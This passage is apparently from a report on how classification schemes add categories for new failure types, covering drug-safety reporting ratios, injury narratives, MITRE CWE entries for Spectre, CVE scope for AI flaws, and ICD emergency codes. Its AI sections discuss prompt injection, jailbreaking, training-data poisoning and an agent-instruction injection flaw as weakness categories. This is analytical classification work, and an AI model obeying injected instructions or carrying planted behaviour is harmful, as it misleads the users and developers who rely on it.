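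The people who monitor drug safety have a way to find unusual combinations without choosing search terms. They receive reports that link a drug to a reaction, usually without knowing how many people took the drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes harm. Instead they ask whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares this share with the reaction's share of the reports about all other drugs:

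PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports of the reaction, and d is the number of other reports.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. The database has 9,800 reports about other drugs, of which 100 mention liver failure. The shares are 10% and about 1.02%, so the PRR is 9.8. This combination easily meets a common screening rule, which requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test result that makes chance an unlikely explanation.

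The calculation requires a code for the reaction. Suppose the 20 reports describe something new, and coders file them under existing codes. Each common code, such as "fatigue" or "nausea", normally accounts for 5% of reports, and a rare one for 0.5%. The signal then depends on which codes the coders choose.

| Where coders put the new reaction | Reports about the drug with that code | Reports about other drugs with that code | PRR |
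|---|---|---|---|
| A category of its own | 20 of 200 | 100 of 9,800 | 9.8 |
| All 20 in one common code | 29 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 2.9 |
| Four in each of five common codes | 13 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 1.3 |
| Four in a rare code | 5 of 200 | 49 of 9,800 | 5.0 |

The 29 reports in the second row are the 20 new ones plus 9 ordinary reports of the same symptom (5% of the remaining 180). The ratio falls to 2.9, which is still high enough to attract attention. When coders spread the new reaction over five common codes, each code has 13 reports where about 10 would be normal. That difference could easily be chance, and the ratio of 1.3 is well below the threshold, so no code shows the harm even though the drug has caused just as much of it.

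Four misfiled reports make little difference to a common code but stand out in a rare one, as in the last row. An analyst who suspects that coders are scattering reports of a new type across existing codes should start with rare codes that have risen a little above their usual level, and read the narratives there. If several of these codes have risen for the same drug at the same time, it makes sense to pool them and recalculate.

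The ratio can also mislead when every code is correct, because it depends on the comparison group. In the CPSC's investigations of individual incidents, for example, fire was the hazard in 173 of 197 hoverboard cases (88%) and 194 of 334 electric scooter and bicycle cases (58%). The PRR for hoverboards and fire is therefore only about 1.5, although fire was by far their most common hazard in these investigations. All three products have lithium-ion batteries, so comparing them with each other obscures the problem they share. A comparison with kick scooters would give a very different result. Staff also chose which incidents to investigate, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the products burn.

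News coverage can distort the ratio too. If doctors read about liver failure and start reporting it more often for one drug, liver failure's share of that drug's reports rises even if the drug has not become more dangerous. A high PRR is therefore only a reason to read the reports.

### Grouping narratives automatically

Programs that group texts by similarity are meant to find a new type without a search term or a suitable code. A simple version measures how many words two narratives have in common. Two of the heated-vest reports contain the word "vest" and two others contain "battery pack", so the program might find these pairs. But the report of the woman who pulled off a smoking jacket and fell on the stairs has more words in common with reports of other falls on stairs, so the program might group it with those instead.

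More capable programs use a language model to convert each narrative into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Charging" and "battery", for example, count as related. A second program then looks for groups of narratives with similar embeddings. An analyst can ignore the groups that match an existing category and look for any that contain narratives from several categories and have recently grown.

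The method groups reports by whatever is most prominent in the text, which in injury records is usually the injury. Tark notes that NEISS narratives describe the injury more than the circumstances that led to it. A program may therefore group together wrist fractures involving hoverboards, ladders and icy pavements. The analyst also has to decide how similar two texts must be to be grouped. A loose setting merges reports about scooter batteries with those about phone batteries, and a strict one splits the reports about the vests back into pairs.

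One remedy is to have a language model first write a sentence on how each incident happened, leaving out the injury, and then group those sentences. However, the model may add a cause that isn't in the record. For the jacket that gave off smoke, it might add a faulty battery, which is right in this case but would be wrong for a jacket that had brushed against a stove. Such additions are easier to catch if the model also quotes the words in the record that support each statement.

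Even a program with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms here, for the same reason as with "scoot". The CPSC expected NEISS to collect about 450,000 product-related records in 2025. Suppose 200 of them involve a new hazard, and the program finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 180 true cases and about 4,500 false ones, so only one flag in 26 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04%.

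The best way to test such a program is on old records whose later history is known. NEISS is well suited to this because the CPSC publishes 20 years of data with narratives. A tester could add the records month by month, starting from 2015, and note when a group of hoverboard injuries first appears and how many useless groups an analyst would have had to read before reaching it. The tester could then compare the date the group appeared with January 2020. A language model trained on recent text that mentions hoverboards would have an advantage, so the test would overstate its ability to find new products. Replacing the product's name with a made-up word would partly correct for this.

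The CPSC plans to use more automation. In February 2026, its acting chairman said it was investing in "AI-enabled workflows" for NEISS, as quoted in *Modernization or Misstep?* (Griffin, 2026), an article for a consumer advocacy group. The tools' false alarm rate will matter a great deal, because someone has to check every flag and the agency lost a fifth of its career staff in the 16 months after January 2025.

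### What the original record has to contain

None of these methods can recover a detail that nobody recorded. Each requires different information, so a form's design also determines which methods will work years later.

| Method | What the record needs | What ruins it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who notices | Unusual details that reach someone who sees many cases | Forms that pass on only codes |
| Watching "other" | Separate codes for "fits nowhere" and "not stated" | Merging the two |
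| Keyword search | The name of the product or cause, in the original words | Short or standardised narratives |
| Proportional reporting ratio | Consistent codes on ordinary reports as well as alarming ones | Spreading one type over many codes |
| Automatic grouping | A description of how the incident happened | Narratives that describe only the injury |

It is easy to give coordinators more space to describe an injury. Until the end of 2018, a NEISS narrative was limited to 142 characters, roughly 25 words, and an age, an injury and a diagnosis could use up most of that. The limit is now 400 characters, so a coordinator has room to write "electric scooter, rented" before anyone has decided that the distinction matters.

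Contact details are much more contentious. Staff discovered the hidden electric bicycles only because they could reach the riders. Such follow-up is rare and often fails. Of about 7,000 NEISS cases the CPSC selects in a year, it reaches 1,025 people and completes 750 investigations. Under the old system, hospitals passed on identifying information only for these investigations.

Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that the CPSC has asked hospitals to send the NEISS-R contractor the names and addresses of all emergency patients. The CPSC says the system will support removing identifying details before the data reaches the agency. Hospital lawyers have questioned the agency's authority to collect the records. In a September letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) called for an immediate suspension and pointed out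 that follow-up investigations make up less than 1% of NEISS cases. Hospitals could keep the contact details and release them only for cases an investigator selects, which would preserve the follow-up calls without a central store of names.

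## Deciding whether a new type needs its own category

A group of similar reports does not always justify a new category. The reports may describe an old problem in a new product, or the group may be too small or too vague to count reliably. A scheme's editors have to judge each case, often with little formal guidance. MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form*, for example, tells submitters to make sure a new weakness is within the list's scope and at a suitable level of abstraction, but says the guidelines on abstraction are "not well-defined".

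### Tests for a new category

An editor can check whether the incidents have a distinct cause and need a distinct remedy, whether there are enough of them, whether coders can apply the definition consistently, and whether an existing category would do.

The cause of a failure should determine what its category covers. Suppose the safety office with the heated vests learns that the same battery pack also overheats in heated gloves. The category should then cover battery packs in clothing, because one for vests would miss the gloves. But records often leave out the cause. Descriptions in CVE records tend to state what an attacker can achieve, such as "gain privileges", or who can carry out the attack, and MITRE points out that neither describes a weakness.

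Separate counts are most useful when the incidents need different remedies. A ladder that collapses may need to be made stronger, while a sound ladder that someone slips off may need better treads. The case for a new category is weaker if an editor can't name anything that a manufacturer, doctor or programmer would do differently. This test isn't absolute, because doctors needed to count the first AIDS cases even though they had no treatment for the disease.

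There is no natural minimum number of cases for a new category. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* says that more than 1,500 CVE records were sorted into about 290 types in a forerunner of the CWE, or roughly five records per type. The number of cases an editor expects matters more than the current number. If five reports arrive this month and the rate doubles every six months, 20 a month will arrive a year from now. A single case may be enough to justify a category if the next one could kill many people.

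To test a definition, an editor can give two coders the same reports and see whether they pick out the same ones. The percentage on which they agree is misleading for a new type, because most reports obviously don't belong to it. A statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 200 reports and each puts 10 in the new category, but only 4 reports are on both lists. The coders agree on these 4 and on the 184 that neither chose, so pₒ is 94%. Since pₑ is 90.5% (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), kappa is only about 0.37. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.816 for two people who independently coded 100 passages from company policies, which researchers usually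 consider strong agreement.

Finally, the editor should try each existing category that might fit and write down why it doesn't. Changing an old category is sometimes better than adding one, and MITRE accepts proposals for both. In 2024 it revised CWE-1039, which concerns inputs that fool automated recognition systems, as an AI-related weakness, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*. Widening an old category keeps the list short, but a later rise in that category's count may reflect only the broader definition.

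### Acting early or waiting

The main reason to add a category early is that, if the failure is spreading, each month of delay hides more incidents than the last. Delay can also make the records worse. Constable explains that companies disclosing flaws often use the wording of a CWE entry as a template for the CVE description. If no entry fits, they use the wording of a poorly fitting one and may leave out details an analyst would later need to recode the flaw.

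The main reason to wait is that the first cases may give a wrong idea of the type. The early American codes for AIDS, for example, had subdivisions that officials later abandoned. Withdrawing a category also makes work for its users. In October 2026 MITRE retired three CWE entries, which covered insecure temporary files, unchecked error conditions and sessions that stay open too long. Anyone studying trends in those weaknesses now has to work out where the old records belong.

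Writing a good definition can also take a lot of expert time. MITRE thanked a working group of 26 people for one entry released that month, CWE-1461, which covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished hardware.

A category that is too broad usually does less damage than one that is too narrow. The editor can add narrower categories beneath a broad one later and still count the total. If the category is too narrow, coders scatter the cases it excludes among older categories, and someone has to recode them. So when a new type is clear but its subdivisions are not, it makes sense to issue one broad category first. MITRE did not do this for the processor flaws known as Spectre.

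### Spectre and its four entries

Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, became public in January 2018. Both arise from a technique for speeding up programs, in which a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Engineers call this discarded work transient execution.

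In one of the first versions, bounds check bypass (CVE-2017-5753), the attacker targets a program that checks whether a position lies inside a list before reading the value there. MITRE's *CWE-1420* gives a code example. The attacker requests a position outside the list, and the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed. It reads the secret value at that position and uses it to choose which part of a second list to load. When the check fails, the processor discards both reads, but the part it loaded stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each part of the second list and works out the secret value from which part is fastest.

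The flaws affected almost every major type of processor, so editors did not have to wait for enough cases. But the CWE had focused on software, and Intel and MITRE did not add a hardware section until about 2020. Before 2024, processor makers sometimes used four older entries for flaws of this kind. Constable explains why none of them fully described bounds check bypass.

| Older entry | What it covers | Why it did not fit |
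|---|---|---|
| CWE-1037 | A processor's optimisations remove or change a protection that the developer built into the software | Too narrow: the attack also works on branches in a program that have other purposes, such as checking data types |
| CWE-1264 | Hardware logic for error handling and security checks passes on data before a check is complete | The affected branch instructions are not that kind of logic |
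| CWE-1303 | Programs share hardware resources, such as caches, in a way that breaks the isolation between them | An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without shared resources |
| CWE-1342 | The processor does not properly clear the traces left by transient execution | Wrongly implies that the processor should clear them, which is impractical or infeasible for this flaw |

CWE-1037 fits some uses of the attack, so a coder who saw only those uses might reasonably have chosen it while another chose something else. CWE-1342 implies a remedy that Constable considers unrealistic. Intel has an interest in that judgement, because the entry puts the fault in the processor rather than the software. The other three objections depend less on who is responsible.

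The lack of a suitable entry is also why Intel's description of CVE-2021-0089 was vague and did not mention what triggered the problem. Using the language of the new CWE-1420, Constable rewrote it to identify the trigger as a "machine clear" caused by self-modifying code. In a machine clear, the processor has to abandon work it has already begun, in this case because the program changed its own instructions. The new description also states that incorrect operations may run transiently and expose data.

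#### What the extra years bought

At the end of 2021, Intel proposed a single new CWE entry to fill some of the gaps. In September 2022, MITRE asked for several entries to replace some of the older ones. It released four on 29 February 2024, just over six years after the flaws became public. Nearly two thirds of that time had passed before Intel made its proposal, so a faster review could have removed only part of the delay.

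The new entries consist of a general one and three more specific ones beneath it.

| New entry | Cause |
|---|---|
| CWE-1420 | Any processor event or wrong prediction that lets operations run transiently and may expose data |
| CWE-1421 | The processor reads data transiently before it has finished checking whether the program may access it |
| CWE-1422 | The processor passes incorrect or outdated data from one operation to another |
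| CWE-1423 | Programs share a predictor, so one can influence the guesses that the processor makes for another |

Intel knew that its own products did not exhibit every flaw of this kind. In the 26 months between its proposal and the release, other companies in the working group supplied examples Intel had not considered, and the group refined the definitions to cover them. The group included Intel's competitors AMD and Arm. Bob Heinemann, who led it, described the work as among the most technically challenging the CWE program had undertaken, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*.

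The entries also include practical advice. For example, MITRE rates isolating sandboxes in separate processes as highly effective, but gives a much lower rating to techniques that only reduce how many instructions can run transiently. A designer who knows the cause can use this advice to choose a remedy.

Counting may not have had to wait for all this. MITRE tells coders to use CWE-1420, the general entry, only if none of the three specific entries fits. CVE-2021-0089 has none of those three causes, so it belongs under CWE-1420. MITRE also lists misprediction of conditional branches, the mechanism of bounds check bypass, as an example of CWE-1420. The general entry alone would therefore have been enough for both flaws that Constable uses to explain why the old list was inadequate.

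If Intel's original proposal resembled CWE-1420, MITRE could probably have issued it in 2022 and added the specific entries two years later. In the meantime, processor makers would have had a better template for their descriptions, and analysts could have counted the flaws together. But coders would have had a fifth entry that overlapped with four others. MITRE wanted to tidy up the whole area at once. That was a reasonable aim, but MITRE has not fully achieved it, since CWE-1264 and CWE-1342 were still active in version 5.0 in October 2026.

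### Whether AI failures are ordinary software failures

People who classify AI failures now face a similar decision. One view is that these failures rarely need new categories, because most come from familiar mistakes in the software around a model. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gives this view some support. In April 2026, it listed 17 weaknesses, of which four were specific to AI and 13 were ordinary ones, such as loading untrusted data or failing to check whether a user has permission.

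| Entry | Weakness |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A system that recognises images, sounds or other complex inputs does not handle inputs altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not adequately check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets the model confuse a user's text with the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

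MITRE (2025) released the newest of these, CWE-1434, in September 2025.

An apparently new failure can fit an old entry. Security specialists use the term "excessive agency" for an AI system that has more power to act than its task requires. MITRE treats it as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. This seems right, because the remedy, as with other programs, is to remove the privileges that the system doesn't need. But an analyst can't use CWE-250 alone to count the flaws that involved AI agents. A second label for the technology would make that possible without a new category for the cause.

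The opposing view is that some AI failures differ from older ones in important ways. Cisco argues that mixing instructions and data makes flaws in AI systems harder to identify and manage than those in traditional software. Another complaint is practical: AI flaws are hard to find in existing records. To study them, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents, described in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those involving the AI supply chain, and those involving attacks on AI itself.

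In an April 2026 note, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* gives little weight to the difference between instructions and data. MITRE reasons that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, and that it doesn't matter whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. It adds that many reported AI flaws ultimately result from common software weaknesses.

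MITRE's reasoning answers well the claim that AI failures can't be weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an old entry is adequate for every one of them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending a database its command and the user's data separately. They have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a language model. Prompt injection therefore passes the remedy test, even though it resembles older attacks. Filing it under CWE-74, the broad entry for injection, would hide the fact that the usual repairs don't work.

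### Which AI flaws can get a CVE number

A new CWE entry will not help analysts count flaws that never get a CVE number. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the behaviour of AI models mostly falls outside the CVE definition, which requires a product weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it.

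NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost every case, and compares an AI model to a database under SQL injection. The database runs commands as designed, and the fault lies in the application that lets an attacker send them. Similarly, a model that misreads a deliberately altered image of a stop sign is applying its parameters as trained. NVIDIA puts the fault in the application, which should have detected or limited such inputs. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour, because users can identify and replace the compromised file.

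NVIDIA's second question makes sense for CVE numbers, which identify individual flaws in particular products, but it doesn't work as an argument against a category. If every model is open to the same attack, the resulting failures may well share a cause, and the CWE exists to describe shared causes. The comparison with databases is also imperfect, because a database that runs a command is doing what its makers intended, while nobody intends a model to reveal private records from its training data. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it also has an interest in who is held responsible.

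The CVE Program published guidance, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, on 18 February 2025. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a working group drafting the program's position on AI flaws and a plan for a blog post about its findings. The group also drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE ID. According to other board minutes, it emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

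This is close to NVIDIA's position, but it can still include many AI failures. For example, GitLab has a CVE number for a flaw that let users insert text into an AI agent's instructions, which the GCVE vulnerability database dates to October 2026. The flaw was in a product that GitLab could repair.

#### What vendors accept

Much also depends on the vendors that assign CVE numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). A vendor is unlikely to assign a number to a failure it doesn't regard as a security flaw.

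Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors' policies on reporting security flaws. They found that 96 vendors had no reporting channel and only 48 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Some of those policies name types of flaw for which the vendor will or will not accept reports.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
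| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a policy that doesn't mention a flaw leaves that flaw's status unclear. But vendors seem much more willing to accept flaws that resemble traditional security problems or threaten their own property. When they exclude a flaw, they most often cite a lack of demonstrable impact, expected model behaviour, or results that nobody can reproduce consistently. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaking on the grounds that it only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing it completely may be infeasible.

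These are good reasons not to pay a reward for a report, but weaker reasons not to count the failure, because a failure can harm people even if nobody knows how to fix it. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with cases in the AI Incident Database and found that most incidents concerned unsafe content, while the vendors concentrated on technical flaws. The comparison has limits, because journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a stolen model. Still, it suggests that vendors often exclude the kinds of failure the public sees most.

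The CVE list doesn't have to include these failures. Its users need to know what to repair, and thousands of records about wrong answers would make that harder to find out. But when a failure is judged not to be a vulnerability, it is also left out of the statistics unless another scheme counts it.

### Telling attacks from weaknesses

Failures within the CVE's scope can still be hard to categorise by cause. MITRE distinguishes an attack, which is what an adversary does, from a weakness, which is the condition that makes the attack possible. Researchers have often named AI failures after attacks, such as prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning. In its April 2026 note, MITRE concedes that it is "still difficult" to separate common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them, even after many discussions in its AI working group.

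The LangChain arithmetic flaw, in which the program ran a model's output as code, is hard to classify. One coder might choose CWE-1427 because the model confused data with instructions, while another might choose CWE-1426 because the program didn't check the output before running it. Both would be right about part of the cause, but the remedies for the two entries differ. A developer may be unable to prevent the injection but still able to stop the program from running whatever the model writes.

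CWE-1434 seems likely to cause disagreement for a different reason. It applies when a model's settings produce an "unacceptably high rate" of wrong or unexpected outputs, and coders may differ widely on what is acceptable. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests film titles would be far too high in one that summarises medical records. MITRE could test for both problems by giving several coders the same set of AI flaws and calculating kappa for each entry.

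Version 5.0 of the CWE, released in October 2026, left the number of weaknesses in MITRE's AI-specific group at four. In its list of changes, MITRE marks every entry whose links to other entries have changed, including the companion group for general weaknesses that appear in AI products, but it does not mark the AI-specific group. A new weakness outside the AI-specific group could still apply to AI, and version 5.0 lets editors record the stage of an AI system's development at which a weakness arises. But jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection, which MITRE has said may need their own entries, still have none in the group.

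## Issuing the category: revision calendars and emergency codes

Coders can't use an approved category until the scheme's managers publish it and the coders' software accepts it. Most managers publish changes on set dates, so even a proposal that nobody opposes has to wait.

Suppose the managers publish a new list every P months and stop taking proposals L months before each one. A proposal that arrives just before the deadline waits L months, and one that arrives just after it waits L + P months. If proposals arrive at random, the average wait is L + P/2. With one list a year and a deadline six months before publication, the wait is 6 to 18 months and averages 12. With three lists a year and a deadline two months before each, the wait is 2 to 6 months and averages 4.

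If incidents double every six months, as in the earlier example, shortening the lag by those eight months, from 26 to 18, reduces the number missed from about 1,660 to about 610.

Publishing a change can also take far longer than deciding on it. In March 2016 a Canadian representative asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to drop "benign" from the ICD-10 term "benign myalgic encephalomyelitis". According to Dx Revision Watch's *Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHA) releases ICD-11 Review Stakeholder consultation*, the committee in charge approved the change that September, for the next release. WHO's *List of Official ICD-10 Updates* has a package for each year from 2014 to 2016, but the next is the 2019 package, dated 1 February 2020, more than three years after the approval.

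### How the ICD changes

The International Statistical Institute adopted the first version of the ICD in 1893, and WHO took it over in 1948. For decades, new diseases got their own categories mainly when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted a whole new edition. The official dates below come from Dublin Core, which sets standards for describing documents and data.

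| Edition | Adopted | In effect | Years since the previous edition took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-6 | 1948 | 1948 | – |
| ICD-7 | May 1956 | January 1958 | 10 |
| ICD-8 | May 1966 | January 1968 | 10 |
| ICD-9 | May 1976 | January 1979 | 11 |
| ICD-10 | May 1990 | January 1993 | 14 |
| ICD-11 | May 2019 | January 2022 | 29 |

The official date is usually the earliest that anyone uses an edition. Countries began using ICD-10 in 1994, for example, by WHO's own account.

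Editions of the ICD came out ten or more years apart, so a disease that doctors first described just after one appeared could wait a decade or more for its own category. The 1989 conference that prepared ICD-10 therefore recommended updates between editions. The first followed in 1996. In 1998 WHO set up a committee for questions about causes of death, and in 2000 it set up another for updates in general. The second committee considers proposals and sends its recommendations to a network of centres that work with WHO on classification. The network advises WHO, which makes the final decision. The heads of these centres approved ICD-10 updates at a meeting each October.

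ICD-11 has a more open process. Anyone can submit a proposal through an online platform, and by May 2026 WHO had processed more than 18,000 from contributors in 99 countries, according to its *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). The latest yearly release came out on 16 February 2026.

Some changes can be made sooner than others. Dx Revision Watch's *A round up of updates on ICD-11* describes a rule that barred code changes at one stage of the schedule but still allowed new synonyms and index entries. This makes sense because a synonym only directs coders to an existing code, so no software has to change. Adding one is a quick way to get coders to file a new disease consistently, although analysts still can't count it separately.

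#### How long countries take

Since 1967, WHO's rules have required member states to use the latest edition of the ICD. But countries can keep ICD-10 "for as long as necessary" without penalty, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025). The United States did not use ICD-10 for deaths until the 1999 data. According to RACmonitor's *Where in the World is ICD-11?*, U.S. hospitals and insurers began using it in 2015, 25 years after the World Health Assembly adopted it.

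According to ACDIS's *ICD-11 officially released*, WHO expects the move to ICD-11 to take one to two years in countries that have simple information systems and have never used the ICD. It expects the move to take four to five years in countries with sophisticated systems, which have more software to change.

In May 2026, WHO counted 132 countries "at various stages of implementation" of ICD-11, but this total is a poor guide to how many use it in practice. WHO's count rose from 35 in 2022 to 64 in 2023, and Dublin Core gives the same total of 132 for May 2024. At that time, 72 countries had begun work such as translation, 50 were running or expanding pilots, and only 14 were collecting or reporting data. These figures add up to 136, so a few countries seem to be in two groups. More countries may have started reporting since then without changing the total.

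Slow adoption matters more now than it did under ICD-10. WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018 and now improves only ICD-11. In an emergency it would issue codes in both editions, but a country that stays with ICD-10 has to create any other new categories itself, as the United States did for AIDS.

### AIDS between two editions

The first report of AIDS, in June 1981, came two and a half years after ICD-9 took effect. WHO did not modify ICD-9 between editions, but American hospitals used a national version, ICD-9-CM, which US officials could change. Interim codes 042, 043 and 044 replaced the residual code 279.19 on 1 October 1986, 64 months after the first report.

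CDC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Infection Codes* (1987) explains that the agency did not wait for the next edition because ICD-10 was still an estimated five or six years away and demand for more specific codes was growing. The estimate was about right for WHO, but the United States did not use ICD-10 for death statistics until the 1999 data. Without interim codes, those statistics would have had no HIV category before then. They have one from the 1987 data onward because officials added the same three numbers to ICD-9, with an asterisk to show that they were not part of the original.

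The new codes divided patients by how the infection had affected them.

| Code | Meaning from 1986 |
|---|---|
| 042 | HIV infection with certain other infections or cancers, that is, AIDS |
| 043 | HIV infection with other listed conditions, then called AIDS-related complex |
| 044 | Any other HIV infection |

Coders had to choose one of the three, and the choice could depend on a doctor's wording. For some illnesses, it was enough that the record listed them alongside HIV, but for others the doctor had to write that HIV was the cause. If the record merely listed *Salmonella* blood poisoning together with HIV, the patient went under 044. If it described the blood poisoning as "due to" HIV, the patient went under 042 and counted as an AIDS case. The CDC acknowledged that this method was difficult and printed a long table of combinations for coders to consult first.

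*Official Authorized Addenda* (Lurie, 1994), a CDC notice of the third revision, gives several reasons for abandoning the division. Doctors had learned more about the disease, and the three codes no longer matched distinct conditions. The lists of illnesses under each code could not keep up with medical reports. Coders were also inconsistent, partly because they could use only one of the three codes and partly because they lacked clear rules for the order of diagnoses.

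From 1 October 1994, hospitals used 042 for everyone who had ever been ill because of HIV, and a new code, V08, for people with the virus but no history of symptoms. Coders recorded each related illness under its own code, as they had been supposed to do since the 1980s. The earlier three-way division had therefore largely repeated information already in the record. A single broad code in 1986 would have avoided much of the confusion, but the CDC had based the division on how doctors sorted their patients at the time, and had expected from the start to revise it.

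The starting date caused a smaller problem. The interim codes began in October 1986, so hospital records for most of that year still used the old code, 279.19. NCHS, the US health statistics office, therefore included 279.19 as well as the new codes, 042 to 044, in its figures for 1986 to 1994. Counting only the new codes would have made HIV cases seem to appear suddenly late in 1986.

### Blank codes for emergencies

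WHO now has a faster method for emergencies. It reserves codes U00 to U49 in the ICD for new diseases of uncertain cause and for emergency use. It published some of these codes before assigning them to a disease. The 2016 version of ICD-10, for example, included code U07.1 four years before WHO assigned it to COVID-19.

Hospital software typically checks each code against a stored list and rejects any that aren't on it. To add an ordinary code, software makers, insurers and statistical offices all have to update their lists. A blank code is already on those lists under a placeholder title such as "Emergency use of U07.1", so when a new disease appears, coders can use the code as soon as WHO announces what it means. *Codes for special purposes*, from Britain's NHS, notes that codes "are not always accessible in electronic systems" in an emergency.

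WHO has used these codes for Zika virus disease (U06.9), a lung disorder linked to vaping (U07.0) and COVID-19 (U07.1). American coders did not benefit from them as quickly as intended.

| Condition | WHO code available | US coding began | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping-related disorder | 24 September 2019 | 1 April 2020 | 190 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 January 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 61 days |
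| Long COVID | September 2020 | 1 October 2021 | About a year |

#### Vaping

In 2019 American doctors began to see patients with severe lung injuries after vaping, which the CDC called EVALI. The CDC consulted WHO, and a new code for the injury, U07.0, took effect on 24 September, according to RACmonitor's *New code for EVALI*. New cases peaked that month. The American Hospital Association's *CDC to implement ICD-10-CM code for vaping-related disorder* (2020) reports that hospitals had admitted more than 2,700 patients by the end of January 2020, and that 60 had died. US coders could not report U07.0 until 1 April, so none of these admissions could carry it.

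The blank code that WHO had reserved for emergencies did not help in the US outbreak because American hospitals use ICD-10-CM, which had no chapter for the U codes. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries April 2020 Addenda* (2020) added the whole chapter, including the note that reserves codes for WHO, along with the entry for vaping. Medicare, the federal health insurer, also had to update the software that sorts hospital claims into payment groups.

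#### COVID-19

WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its classification committee met the next day, and WHO assigned U07.1 under the temporary name "2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease". When the disease got its permanent name on 11 February, only the code's title had to change.

On 20 February, the CDC announced in *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020) that it would introduce the code on the usual date, eight months after WHO's decision. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March, and five days later the CDC used emergency powers to bring the date forward to 1 April. CDC (2020) called this change outside the normal cycle "unprecedented". A coding specialist quoted by AAPC (2020), a trade association for medical coders, said that a new American code usually takes at least a year.

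The new code for vaping illness had probably made this easier, because the U chapter was already due to take effect on 1 April and software makers were preparing for a rare spring update. Until then, emergency departments recorded COVID-19 under B97.29, a residual code for "other" coronaviruses, so cases from the first months of the American epidemic are harder to count.

The time from first report to a code routinely available in US hospitals was about five years shorter for COVID-19 than for AIDS. Blank codes and emergency powers explain only part of the difference. Scientists identified the coronavirus within weeks and soon had a test for it, but took about two years to find HIV. WHO could therefore define U07.1 by a laboratory result, while the first AIDS codes had to rely on lists of associated illnesses.

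Even the date of issue can be uncertain. WHO added a second code, U07.2, for patients diagnosed without a positive test. *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (WHO, 2024) dates both codes to February 2020, but the update notice, *Addition of code for Suspected COVID-19* (WHO, 2020), gives March for U07.2. Someone measuring the lag for suspected cases should use the notice, because coders could not have followed the instruction before WHO approved it.

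#### Long COVID

In September 2020, WHO approved a code, U09, for people who remained ill for months after COVID-19. Nobody yet knew whether their symptoms were late effects of the virus, a long course of the same illness or something else. WHO therefore chose the neutral name "post COVID-19 condition", which let coders link a patient's fatigue or breathlessness to an earlier infection without deciding how the infection had led to it.

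In the United States, this code went through more of the normal process. Officials reviewed a proposal for U09.9 on 10 March 2021 and took comments until 9 April, according to RACmonitor's *Arriving Soon* (2021). The code took effect almost six months later, on 1 October 2021, the date of the regular update, as CDC's *New ICD-10-CM code for Post-COVID Conditions* (2022) confirms. The CDC could probably have moved faster, because the national emergency was still in force and the U chapter was in place.

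A problem with the definition emerged during the comment period. WHO's instructions exclude patients who still have COVID-19. RACmonitor pointed out that someone could have lasting symptoms from one infection and then catch the virus again, in which case both codes would be correct. A rule against using them together would have forced coders to leave out one of the two conditions.

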